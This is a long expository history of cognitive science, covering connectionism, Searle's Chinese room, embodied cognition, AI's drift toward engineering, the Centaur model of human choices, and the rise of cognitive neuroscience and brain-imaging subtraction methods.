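Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent who loves whom. He gave each person and each role a pattern of numbers, multiplied every number in a person's pattern by every number in their role's pattern, and added the two people's sets of products position by position. For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover's role (1, 1) and the loved one's role (1, −1).

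| Combination | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as the lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as the loved one | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum of the two) | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| "Mary loves John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two thoughts have different patterns, and a network can compute who is in each role. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it averages the two numbers in each row, which gives 1 and 2, the pattern for John. But no single number in the combined pattern represents John alone.

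Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to this in 1990. They argued that in a symbol system, the symbol for John is physically present whenever the thought is, so it can affect what the system does next, whereas in Smolensky's sum it is not there until something extracts it. David Chalmers answered by training one network to compress sentences into patterns of activity and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. The second network succeeded on sentences it had not been trained on, without first unpacking them, so structure can guide processing even when the parts are not separately present.

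This still does not explain why every human mind is systematic, since a network with different training might not be. Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbol theorists have the same problem, because one can write a symbolic program that accepts "John" only before the verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a theory of the mind must explain systematicity, but their own theory needed an extra assumption to do so. Researchers now ask similar questions about large language models.

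### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle doubted that any program, symbolic or otherwise, could give a machine understanding. One of his targets in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was Schank's work on programs that answer questions about stories. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out other characters and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Since he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

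Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply think he might then have two separate sets of beliefs, and that when speaking English he would be unaware of the beliefs he expressed in Chinese. This idea is strange, but anyone who had memorised a program of that size would be strange too, so Searle's intuition about such a person may not be reliable.

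Others suggested connecting the room to cameras and mechanical arms to link the symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replied that he would receive more symbols without knowing that some came from a camera. A third group proposed a program that simulates each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle compared this to a man opening and closing water valves in the same pattern, and argued that this would not produce understanding either.

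If Searle is right, his argument counts against networks as much as against symbol systems, because it denies that computation of any kind is sufficient for a mind. He accepted representation, holding that people's thoughts really are about things, and attributed this to the biology of the brain. He also had no objection to using programs as models, so a psychologist could accept the whole argument and keep simulating memory.

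### Situated, embodied and dynamical approaches

Some researchers thought the symbolic theory went wrong by studying the mind apart from the world. In *Cognition in Practice* (1988), the anthropologist Jean Lave reported that shoppers got 98 per cent of their price comparisons right in the supermarket but only 59 per cent of the problems on an arithmetic test. The supermarket figure is too high for a fair comparison, because shoppers could give up on a calculation that became too hard. Lave also described a man on a diet who needed three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He measured out two-thirds of a cup, patted it into a circle on a board, marked a cross on it and removed one quarter. He used the cheese and the board to find the right amount instead of multiplying the fractions.

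Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made a related point about plans in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She studied people using a photocopier that gave instructions based on a plan it attributed to them. They often got stuck when they were not following that plan, because the machine could detect little of what they did. She concluded that people use plans as a resource and work out most of the action as they go. Lave and Suchman rejected the idea that a symbolic program in the head controls behaviour, but this did not require them to deny that people represent things. Simon and Alonso Vera replied in 1993 that a symbol system can also take in new information at every step, so findings like these do not refute the symbolic theory in general.

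Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at UCSD, kept both computation and representation but applied them to groups of people and their instruments as well as to individuals. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) he described how a navy crew finds its ship's position. Two sailors take bearings on landmarks, a third writes them down, and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The crew and its instruments compute the position together, though no individual does the whole calculation.

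Advocates of embodied cognition hold that the body shapes thought. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things through physical experience, as when they say that prices rise. Their view still allows for representation, but it rejects symbols that have no connection to the senses. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) and rejected central representations, though he kept computation. His robots moved around offices and avoided obstacles without building an internal map, because layers of simple control circuits connected their sensors to their motors.

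The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned both in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms spin faster and swing outwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. An engineer could instead build a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates a correction. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work like this, and that differential equations would then describe it better than programs would.

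This is a good description of tasks such as keeping one's balance, in which the body and its surroundings constantly interact. But William Bechtel argued that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the valve uses the angle to respond to that speed. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio raised the harder problem of thoughts about absent things. Someone deciding what food to buy next week cannot be responding to food in front of them, and it is hard to explain how they decide without assuming that they represent the food in some way.

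### New alliances and departures

These disputes divided people within the same discipline. Pinker, a psychologist, joined Prince, a linguist, in attacking a theory by two other psychologists. Networks appealed to psychologists interested in learning and to people who wanted models closer to the brain. Philosophers and linguists were prominent among the defenders of symbols, though the linguist Lakoff welcomed networks. In the early 1990s Prince and Smolensky, who had been on opposite sides, developed optimality theory together. In this theory, each language has a ranked set of constraints, and speakers choose the form that best satisfies them. It drew on Smolensky's work on networks and became one of the main approaches to the study of sound patterns.

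Many other linguists gradually left cognitive science, and their conflict with psychologists had begun before connectionism. In the 1960s psychologists tested whether sentences with more of Chomsky's transformations took longer to understand. Early results suggested that they did, but later ones did not, and linguists were revising the grammar faster than psychologists could test it. Chomsky's followers could reply that a grammar describes speakers' knowledge ("competence"), not the steps they take when speaking or listening ("performance"), and that one must describe this knowledge before asking how people learn or use it. Seidenberg and Plaut explain that Rumelhart and McClelland reversed this order by starting with learning and use. If they were right, a grammar was only an approximate summary of what a network does. Linguists who disagreed had little reason to stay and argue, because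 linguistics had its own departments and journals, where grammars still counted as explanations.

Anthropologists also had doubts. Componential analysis had promised to show how people classify their relatives, but in 1964 Robbins Burling pointed out that many different analyses fit the same set of kinship terms, and that the terms alone don't show which one is in people's heads. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Clifford Geertz argued that culture exists in public actions and symbols rather than in people's heads, and that an anthropologist has to interpret it much as a critic interprets a text. An anthropologist who agreed with him had little use for a program that simulated one person's reasoning. Many cognitive scientists treated culture as a complication to deal with later.

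Bender writes that research on cognition lies outside mainstream anthropology, and that the anthropologists who do it often work in other departments, as Hutchins did. She also traces distributed and embodied cognition partly to anthropology. Some of anthropology's ideas therefore remain in cognitive science, though most of the anthropologists have left the field and now write very few of its papers.

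### Whether the theory dissolved or widened

Gentner thinks the computational theory widened. She recalls "scathing dismissals" on both sides of the argument over networks, but points out that the journal and the conference accepted connectionist work. The result was a broader idea of what a representation can be. In her view, the extreme claim that cognition is in the environment never became mainstream, while embodied cognition had more influence.

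Most of the challenges fit this reading. The units in Rumelhart and McClelland's network represent sounds, and the network computes one pattern from another. Pinker and Prince themselves said that the network mostly revised the symbolic theory, although its designers wanted to do without rules. Hutchins located computation outside the head, and Lakoff and Johnson tied representation to the body. All of them could accept the objective in the Sloan report, which mentioned representation and computation but not symbols. Van Gelder and Skinner could not, so the wider theory still excludes some views.

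But the narrower theory had also given people in different disciplines a common way to write down their results, as explicit rules. A researcher could take a rule from one discipline and test it with another's methods, as Berko did. Nobody can read a rule of English off the 211,600 connections in Rumelhart and McClelland's network. By 2000 a linguist and a network modeller could agree that the mind computes over representations and still disagree about whether a finished explanation of the past tense would be a grammar or a trained network. The wider theory included them both but gave them much less help in using each other's work.

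## Artificial intelligence moves toward engineering, 1980 to 2026

While linguists and network modellers argued over what would count as a finished explanation, most AI researchers stopped trying to explain the mind. They had given cognitive science the idea that a program could be a theory. They left cognitive science mainly because they could build careers on systems that performed well, whether or not they worked the way the mind does.

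### Programs as theories of thinking

When Allan Collins introduced *Cognitive Science* in its first issue, his list of the field's methods included protocol analysis, as Gentner (2010) recalls in *Psychology in Cognitive Science*. The researcher asks someone to think aloud while solving a problem, then compares what the person says with the steps of a program. Newell and Simon relied heavily on this method. In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

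DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Someone working on it might say that two fives make ten, so T is 0 and 1 carries. The next column adds two L's and the carried 1, so R must be odd. In the leftmost column, R is at least 5 plus 1, so it must be 7 or 9. The person may then notice the column where O plus E gives O. That can happen only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9, which leaves 7 for R.

A program could instead find the answer by trying all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine remaining digits, but it would be a poor theory of the person, who never considered most of them. A program that inferred that R was odd at the same point as the person, and got stuck in the same place, would be a better theory even if it were slower. People leave out some of their steps when they report them aloud, but these reports provided evidence about human reasoning that a count of the Logic Theorist's proofs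 could not.

AI researchers also tried to write down what people know. Patrick Hayes described the everyday physics of liquids in more than 80 statements, including that unsupported water on a flat surface spreads out. People would rarely say this, but Gentner points out that they act on it when they rush to put a cloth in the path of a spill. A psychologist could treat such a list as a hypothesis about human knowledge, and an engineer could give it to a robot.

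### Expert systems

Commercial AI grew partly out of this psychological work. Newell had developed PSG, a programming language for modelling thought as if-then rules that act on a small store of current information, much like a person's short-term memory. *Cognitive science and knowledge engineering* traces a later language, OPS5, back to PSG. John McDermott and his colleagues used OPS5 to write R1, a program for configuring the VAX computers sold by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The article describes R1 as probably the most significant commercial expert system ever built, because it seems to have been the first to succeed commercially.

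A rule in such a system might be that the program should start another cabinet if one is full and parts remain. A psychologist's model could contain a rule of the same form. But the manufacturer needed complete orders and parts that fitted together, and had no reason to care whether a human technician would have filled the cabinets in that order. The programmers could therefore add a rule that no technician would think of if it gave better results.

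Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project in the early 1980s, and interest in AI grew elsewhere too. Hardware designers, programming-language specialists and application programmers joined the field, and relatively few of them were interested in the mind. Those who built expert systems still interviewed experts about how they solved problems, but unlike Newell and Simon, they wanted the experts' knowledge and could discard their way of thinking.

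### Separate meetings and different tests

AI researchers did not need the Cognitive Science Society to meet or publish. They had held an international conference since 1969 and published their own journal since 1970. American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979, the same year as the Cognitive Science Society. A young computer scientist who could afford only one conference had good reason to choose the one a computer science department would recognise.

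In speech recognition, statistical methods made it easier still to leave psychology out. A program can choose among possible transcriptions by finding the words W that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. The first term is the probability of that sound if someone says those words, and the second is the probability of the words themselves. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If "recognise speech" occurs once in ten million phrases and "wreck a nice beach" once in a billion, the program will prefer "recognise speech" by a factor of about 67. It can estimate all these numbers from recordings and text, without any account of what the speaker meant or how a listener understands it.

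Research on written language moved the same way. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analyzed papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, and Gentner cites their finding that from 1980 onwards, work on probabilistic models, classification and statistical parsing grew sharply, while work on the meaning of words and the planning of dialogue declined. Gentner considered the big loss in cognitive science to be the decline of research on how people represent knowledge, because this had been the field's main topic when the society began.

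Shared benchmarks reinforced the change. From the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA had speech researchers test their programs on the same sets of recordings and compare error rates. This made progress easy to measure and made exaggerated claims harder to sustain. But the benchmarks counted every error against a program, even errors that a good model of human listening should make, such as mishearing a word that people often mishear in a noisy room.

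Many psychological models fail the engineers' test just as badly. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, give the example of Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target. In its original form, the time is

a + b log₂(2D/W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. Doubling the distance adds the same amount of time as halving the width. The law is accurate, but it cannot move a pointer. In AI, by contrast, a theory of how to do a task has to produce a machine that does it.

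Jobs in industry widened the gap between AI and cognitive science. In 2019 Gentner remarked that many AI researchers worked for companies on projects that did not require thinking about the nature of cognition. She gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much these jobs contributed, and by then the field had been changing for decades.

Some AI researchers continued to look for unified theories of the mind. Langley, in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, describes this work as different from the rest of AI in its aims and methods. The group was small. A 2011 symposium on cognitive systems had 76 registrants, which *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011) calls an excellent turnout for its first year. Participants wanted to move beyond standardised problem sets but were unsure how else to evaluate a complete system.

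### Forbus's diagnosis

Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, discussed the relationship between the two fields in *AI and Cognitive Science* (2010). He complained that reviewers demanded experiments on people even from papers whose contribution was a model. Gentner repeated the complaint in 2019, citing him.

Davies and Francis, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*, explain why this demand was hard on modellers. A student who runs an experiment has less time to improve the program, and a computer science hiring committee may regard the experiment as a waste of time. A student who borrows someone else's data can model only what that person chose to measure. Even a close match shows only that the program and the people produce the same results, not that they go through the same steps.

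Davies and Francis compare the situation to a field that judges every vehicle by its speed and grip on the road, and so cannot assess the first aeroplane. They also warn that strict definitions of cognitive science would exclude some of its best-known work. Schank's scripts would fail a rule requiring every project to use methods from more than one discipline. Ross Quillian's 1968 work on how memory stores meanings would fail even a rule requiring authors to relate their findings to another discipline, although it directly inspired an influential psychological theory seven years later.

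By 2019 Forbus and Paul Rosenbloom had a broader explanation. The Cognitive Science Society described its goal as understanding the human mind, which is also the goal of cognitive psychology. Psychologists had begun to use more computation, so little distinguished the two fields. Rosenbloom and Forbus proposed that cognitive science should study intelligence of every kind, in people, animals and machines, and should treat theories and working applications as contributions in their own right. They accepted that such work would need forms of evaluation other than experiments, and that these often give less confidence in a result.

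Reviewers' demands probably drove away some modellers who would have liked to stay in cognitive science, and may have contributed to the fall in AI submissions to its journal. They do not explain why AI as a whole moved away. Expert systems and statistical speech recognition were well established long before Forbus wrote, and their builders did not need a psychology journal. A more welcoming cognitive science society would have kept only a minority of AI researchers.

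### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Psychologists' interest in AI revived with language models, networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. These models grew out of the statistical work that had drawn AI away from psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned one into a model of human behaviour, called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

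To build Centaur, Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each entry contains the instructions followed by one participant's entire session, trial by trial. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small number of additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. Only errors in predicting people's responses affected the training, so Centaur did not learn to write instructions.

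For the main test, Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and then predicted the choices of the rest. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice a person makes, its error is −ln *p*. An even guess between two options has an error of 0.69, and a correct prediction made with certainty has an error of zero. Centaur's average error was 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or 56 per cent, and the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, or 57 per cent.

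Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that differed from anything in the training data.

| New element in the test | Centaur's error | Llama's error | Psychological model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option in a gambling task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Errors cannot be compared across rows because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. In the gambling task, the psychological model's constants came from an experiment with only two options, so the comparison favours Centaur. The improvement over Llama is more informative because it appears in every row and both models had the same general knowledge of language.

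A model given a participant's earlier choices could predict the next one partly by continuing the person's habits. Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur play some games by itself, using its own earlier choices. In a gambling game with two options, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. They also used the "two-step task", where a player chooses a spaceship, lands on a planet and may find treasure. Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet, but on a rare trip to the green one the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose ship A again. One who thinks about where the ships usually go will switch to ship B, which normally flies to the green planet. Centaur's behaviour varied much as people's does, including both strategies and mixtures of them.

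Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing the two-step task. For people reading sentences, the correlation with the scans improved by an average of only 0.007, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

### Prediction and mechanism

Critics of Centaur accept that it predicts many experiments well but object to calling it a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out that Centaur's training rewards agreement with human choices, so such agreement is not surprising. It adds that many different mechanisms could produce this agreement, which is similar to a point McCulloch and Pitts made about nets of neurons in 1943. Da Pelo and colleagues also gave information about the two-step task to other language models that had no special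 training on it. These models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference, and they also matched brain activity well.

This is good evidence that a model can achieve a close fit on the two-step task without Centaur's psychological training or a humanlike mechanism. It is weaker evidence about the other experiments in Psych-101, and it does not show that Centaur's mechanism differs from the human one.

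*Not Even Wrong* (2025) compares Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to specify the basic machinery of thought. It argues that such a theory must rule out some behaviour as impossible for a mind built that way. Centaur does fail to predict some non-human behaviour. In economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of human players' moves and 35 per cent of an artificial player's. But someone could probably train the same network on the artificial player's moves instead. Pinker and Prince had made a similar objection to the past-tense network, which could learn to reverse words as easily as to copy them.

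*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies even that Centaur performs many different tasks, arguing that it has only one, completing a story, and that the experiments just supply different stories. This argument is less convincing because it depends on how one describes a task. One could equally say that a person has only one task, turning sensations into movements, but psychologists would still want to distinguish remembering a list from choosing a gamble.

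Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, object to the attempt to build models that mimic human intelligence. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports that they call this "makeism". In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they and their colleagues recommend using AI instead as a source of concepts, proofs and simulations for building theories. For instance, a psychologist could use the mathematics of computation to check whether a proposed way of making decisions would take longer than a human lifetime.

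They also proved that learning a model of human cognition from examples of behaviour, even approximately, is NP-hard unless one makes further assumptions about the possible models. No known method always solves an NP-hard problem without the amount of computation growing explosively as the problem gets bigger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The theorem is a reason to doubt that more data and bigger networks must eventually yield a copy of the mind. It does not rule out useful predictions about particular experiments, and human behaviour may have regularities that make the problem easier than the general case.

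*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) adds that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and that AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories. A EurekAlert! release about the paper compares AI models with tide tables, which nobody thinks explain the tides. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a use for Centaur, since an accurate table can reveal where a theory of the tides goes wrong.

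### What has returned

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way. In an experiment they reanalysed, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

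Suppose that, of four experts, only the best likes product A and only the two weakest like product B. Counting ratings gives A one point and B two. If the ratings are instead worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, from the best expert to the weakest, A has one point and B has 0.375. The strict strategy uses the count alone unless there is a tie. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the two scores. Under their choice formula, with its noise setting at 1, the chance of choosing A is 27 per cent with the count alone and 45 per cent with an even average. The new model fitted the data as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can understand it and test it on new people.

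Psychologists are clearly using AI as an instrument again. Wulff and Mata (2025) suggest that language models could also help cognitive scientists integrate their research and make their concepts clearer and more formal. Wulff is one of Centaur's authors. Guest warns in the EurekAlert! release that researchers who leave theoretical work to AI may get stuck in existing theories and fail to train their successors. Binz and colleagues avoided some of this risk because they themselves chose which explanation to pursue, wrote the formula and revised it.

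AI researchers have found psychology a useful source of tests. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, showed a similar distance effect, as well as priming, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. CogBench, which Binz and colleagues also used, applies ten measures of behaviour from psychology to language models. Such tests can reveal habits that an ordinary benchmark score would not show. But a network trained on human writing might pick up a human pattern from the text, so a shared effect is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

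The idea that AI can serve as a theory of the mind has returned, but mainly as a proposal. Even Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025) finds that AI applications for analysing cognition often prioritise pattern recognition over theory. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) proposes more lifelike experiments and models that tackle problems closer to those people solve. This might give AI and cognitive science a shared task again.

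None of this yet brings back the situation of the 1970s, when the same program could contribute to both fields. Psychologists can use a language model to improve a formula for product choices without changing how anyone builds language models, and engineers can use a psychologist's task without accepting any theory of how people do it. Binz and colleagues suggest examining how Centaur processes information, deriving hypotheses about people from it and testing them in new experiments. If one of those hypotheses held up, Centaur would contribute to psychological theory in roughly the way Newell and Simon intended their programs to.

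## The growth of cognitive neuroscience, 1978 to 2026

While AI researchers were leaving cognitive science for engineering, psychologists were forming a partnership with brain researchers. Miller had given neuroscience a minor place among his six disciplines, and the Sloan Foundation gave the brain researcher Michael Gazzaniga only one of its smaller grants. But by 2015 some philosophers were arguing that cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brain structures and activity carry out mental processes, was replacing cognitive science as Miller's generation had conceived it.

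### From a small grant to a new field

Gazzaniga, who worked at Cornell Medical School in New York, was known for his studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. He and Miller began exchanging stories in the late 1970s. In his autobiographical chapter, *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, he recalls taking Miller on his hospital rounds. Miller remarked that psychologists had to rush college students to get them to make errors, whereas these patients made them with little effort. One man, who had fallen down a staircase, answered "Yes, sir" whenever the scanner technician asked if he was comfortable. The technician thought nothing was wrong with him until Gazzaniga asked the man if he was the King of Siam and he again answered "Yes, sir."

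Gazzaniga's work on neglect shows what the two men hoped to gain from each other's fields. People with damage to the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, often ignore everything to the left of where they are looking. In 1979 Gazzaniga, Bruce Volpe and Joseph LeDoux showed such patients two pictures at once, one on each side, and asked whether they were the same. The patients answered accurately, even though they could name only the picture on the right and denied having seen one on the left. They had evidently processed the left-hand picture well enough to compare it with the other without being aware of it, which a doctor would have missed by only asking them to name what they saw.

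According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *About CNS*, Gazzaniga and Miller named the field in a New York taxi on their way to a dinner for scientists from Cornell and Rockefeller universities. Neither would say which of them thought of the name. They used the Sloan grant to set up a Cognitive Neuroscience Institute, which UC Santa Barbara's copy of Gazzaniga's CV dates to 1982. The institute then published the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, as FABBS's *Michael Gazzaniga, PhD* recounts, and the first volume appeared in 1989. Gazzaniga founded the society in 1993.

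Much of the money came from the James S. McDonnell Foundation in St Louis. In 1980 it gave $5.5 million to Washington University, in the same city, for a centre to study higher brain function, according to WashU's *Empowering a community*. Gazzaniga later helped persuade the foundation to support cognitive neuroscience more widely, and in 1989 it joined the Pew Charitable Trusts in their $12 million programme. More than a dozen universities competed for six grants of $1.2 million each, Pennisi reported. The winners included Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins and a group of institutions in La Jolla, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*.

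The programme also paid individuals to cross between disciplines. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* describes two-year research grants of $30,000 a year, preferably for work that required at least two subfields, and one-year grants for scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in another field. This was a stronger condition than Sloan's, which a university could meet by holding a seminar. A psychologist who spends a year learning to record from nerve cells can then design and review experiments that she could not have before.

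Students could get a shorter version of this training at a summer institute, where about 70 at a time spent two weeks attending lectures and watching neuroscientists dissect human brains. The James S. McDonnell Foundation committed $252,091 to the institutes of 1999 to 2001, or about $1,200 a student. Gazzaniga, who ran the institute for 20 years, writes that most of the scientists presenting cognitive neuroscience at the large Society for Neuroscience convention had attended it. He is not a neutral judge, but if he is right, this inexpensive course was a very effective use of a grant.

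### Subtracting one scan from another

These grants arrived just as researchers were learning to measure activity in healthy human brains. Until then, they had mostly inferred what a part of the brain does from what people could no longer do after injuring it. This is risky because the rest of the brain may work differently after an injury. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer injected into the blood to detect where blood flow increases. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), developed in the early 1990s, tracks changes in blood oxygen and needs no injection.

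A single scan reveals little about any particular mental process, because the whole brain is always active. Researchers therefore scan people doing two tasks that are supposed to differ in one process, and subtract one scan from the other. Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988) did this with a series of four tasks in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*. Volunteers looked at a point on a screen, then looked at it while seeing or hearing nouns, then repeated the nouns aloud, and then said a verb that suited each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". A longer report in the new journal, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, describes the kinds of areas that became active.

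| Comparison | Process it was meant to isolate | Areas that became more active |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing nouns, minus looking at the point | Taking in a word | Visual areas for seen words, auditory areas for heard words |
| Repeating nouns, minus seeing or hearing them | Speaking | Areas that control movement |
| Saying a verb, minus repeating nouns | Using the word's meaning | Further areas, including part of the left frontal lobe |

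Suppose that taking in a word adds *w* to the activity of some area, speaking adds *s* and using the meaning adds *m*. The last subtraction is then

(w + s + m) − (w + s) = m

The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders had reasoned the same way in the 1860s, when he subtracted reaction times to estimate how long a mental step takes. The subtraction works only if the simpler task does not already include the added step and adding it leaves the other steps unchanged.

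Neither assumption is safe here. Most people cannot look at a familiar word without understanding it, so volunteers process the noun's meaning even when they only repeat it. If processing meaning adds six units of activity to an area in the verb task and four in the repetition task, the difference is only two, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the area has little to do with meaning. Choosing a verb also takes attention, and the volunteer has to reject other verbs that would fit. Petersen and colleagues described the last group of areas as responding to "semantic or attentional demands" because the subtraction could not separate the two.

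A researcher therefore needs a psychological theory of both tasks to interpret the scans. Two psychologists who disagree about what people do when they think of a verb will label the same active area differently.

### The argument that cognitive neuroscience took over

Cognitive scientists had long had a reason not to study the brain, since Marr's levels suggested that they could study the mind's programs without knowing about the hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* explains that philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Fodor generalised this idea as multiple realisability. If creatures with very different bodies can have the same mental state, detailed knowledge of one kind of body will not reveal what that state is.

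In *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, Boone and Piccinini (2015) rejected this separation of psychology from neuroscience. They discussed the carburettor, a standard example of multiple realisability because it can be made from iron, zinc or plastic and still mix fuel with air. But a plastic carburettor from a lawnmower will not work in a truck, so anyone who knows the part's job and the engine it must fit also knows a good deal about what the part must be like. In the brain, structure also limits function. A nerve cell cannot fire again immediately after firing, which limits it to about 1,000 signals a second and rules out any code that would need more. As with the carburettor, a theory of function also limits what the structure can be. A psychologist who thinks people store memories as a computer does, each at its own address, must expect to find something in the brain that works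 as an address.

Boone and Piccinini proposed explaining cognition through mechanisms at many levels. In their sketch of vision, single cells respond to lines at particular angles, and groups of these cells detect edges. A larger area made up of such groups works out the boundaries of objects, and together with other areas it represents the objects themselves. Each level explains the one above it, and several levels compute over representations. This differs from reducing psychology to chemistry, because they argued that a molecule's effect on behaviour remains unexplained until someone has traced it through cells, circuits and larger systems.

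Boone and Piccinini concluded that cognitive science as traditionally conceived was "on its way out", and that cognitive psychology and the relevant parts of neuroscience were merging. The history of laboratory work supports their claim about the merger. Neuroscientists in the 1980s who wanted to connect cells with behaviour adopted tasks that psychologists had designed to measure errors and reaction times, then revised those tasks based on what they recorded. Boone and Piccinini also said that all six of the old disciplines still take part, but their account of how the work fits together is mostly about two of them.

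### An uneasy partnership

Cooper and Shallice (2010), in *Cognitive neuroscience*, called the relationship between cognitive science and neuroscience a "troubled marriage". They saw a tension between the cognitive scientists' more sophisticated concepts and the growing power of biological methods. They expected the field to be useful in mental health and education if it kept the cognitive perspective. Teachers need that perspective because learning that part of a child's brain is less active than usual during reading does not tell them whether the child struggles to recognise letters or to turn them into sounds, and they would teach the child differently in each case.

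*Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) argues that psychologists and neuroscientists build their models from different basic elements, to explain different experiments, and test them by different methods. Miller's chunks, for example, help to predict how much people can remember, but there may be no piece of tissue that corresponds to a chunk. If the parts of a psychologist's model do not match parts of the brain, the model can't simply be one level in a mechanism. Boone and Piccinini could answer that the psychologist should then revise the model. That seems too strict when the model predicts what people remember better than any neural model yet does.

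Fodor doubted that the scans were worth the money. In a 1999 essay in the *London Review of Books*, he accepted that thinking happens somewhere in the head, but asked what a theory of thinking would gain from knowing exactly where. In 2006 the psychologist Max Coltheart made the complaint more precise. He examined imaging studies that claimed to test psychological theories and argued that none had produced data that could decide between two competing theories, though he left open whether future studies might.

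For example, one theory might be that people find a verb for "cake" by searching what they know about cakes, and another that they recall which words often occur near it. Both theories include a step that repeating the noun does not require, so both predict that some area will be more active in the verb task. Finding such an area therefore does not favor either theory. A scan can distinguish between them only if they predict different patterns of activity, and theories that psychologists developed from errors and reaction times usually do not predict where in the brain activity will occur.

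### Brain data that bore on a theory

Petersen and colleagues thought their scans bore on a traditional neurological theory of reading, in which the brain must convert a written word into sound before the word can be understood or spoken. If so, seeing words should activate the areas that respond to heard words. It did not, and Petersen and colleagues concluded that words can take several parallel routes to speech and meaning. This is reasonable evidence that the brain doesn't have to convert words into sound, at least common ones, though a scan can miss weak activity. But Coltheart and other psychologists had already proposed more than one route, partly because some brain-damaged patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, while others have the opposite problem.

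A later experiment by several of the same researchers is a better answer to Coltheart. People who practise giving verbs for the same list of nouns become faster. They might be doing the same search more quickly, or they might have stopped searching and be recalling their earlier answers. Response times alone fit both explanations. But if people are recalling their answers, their brain activity should come to resemble their activity when they merely repeat a word.

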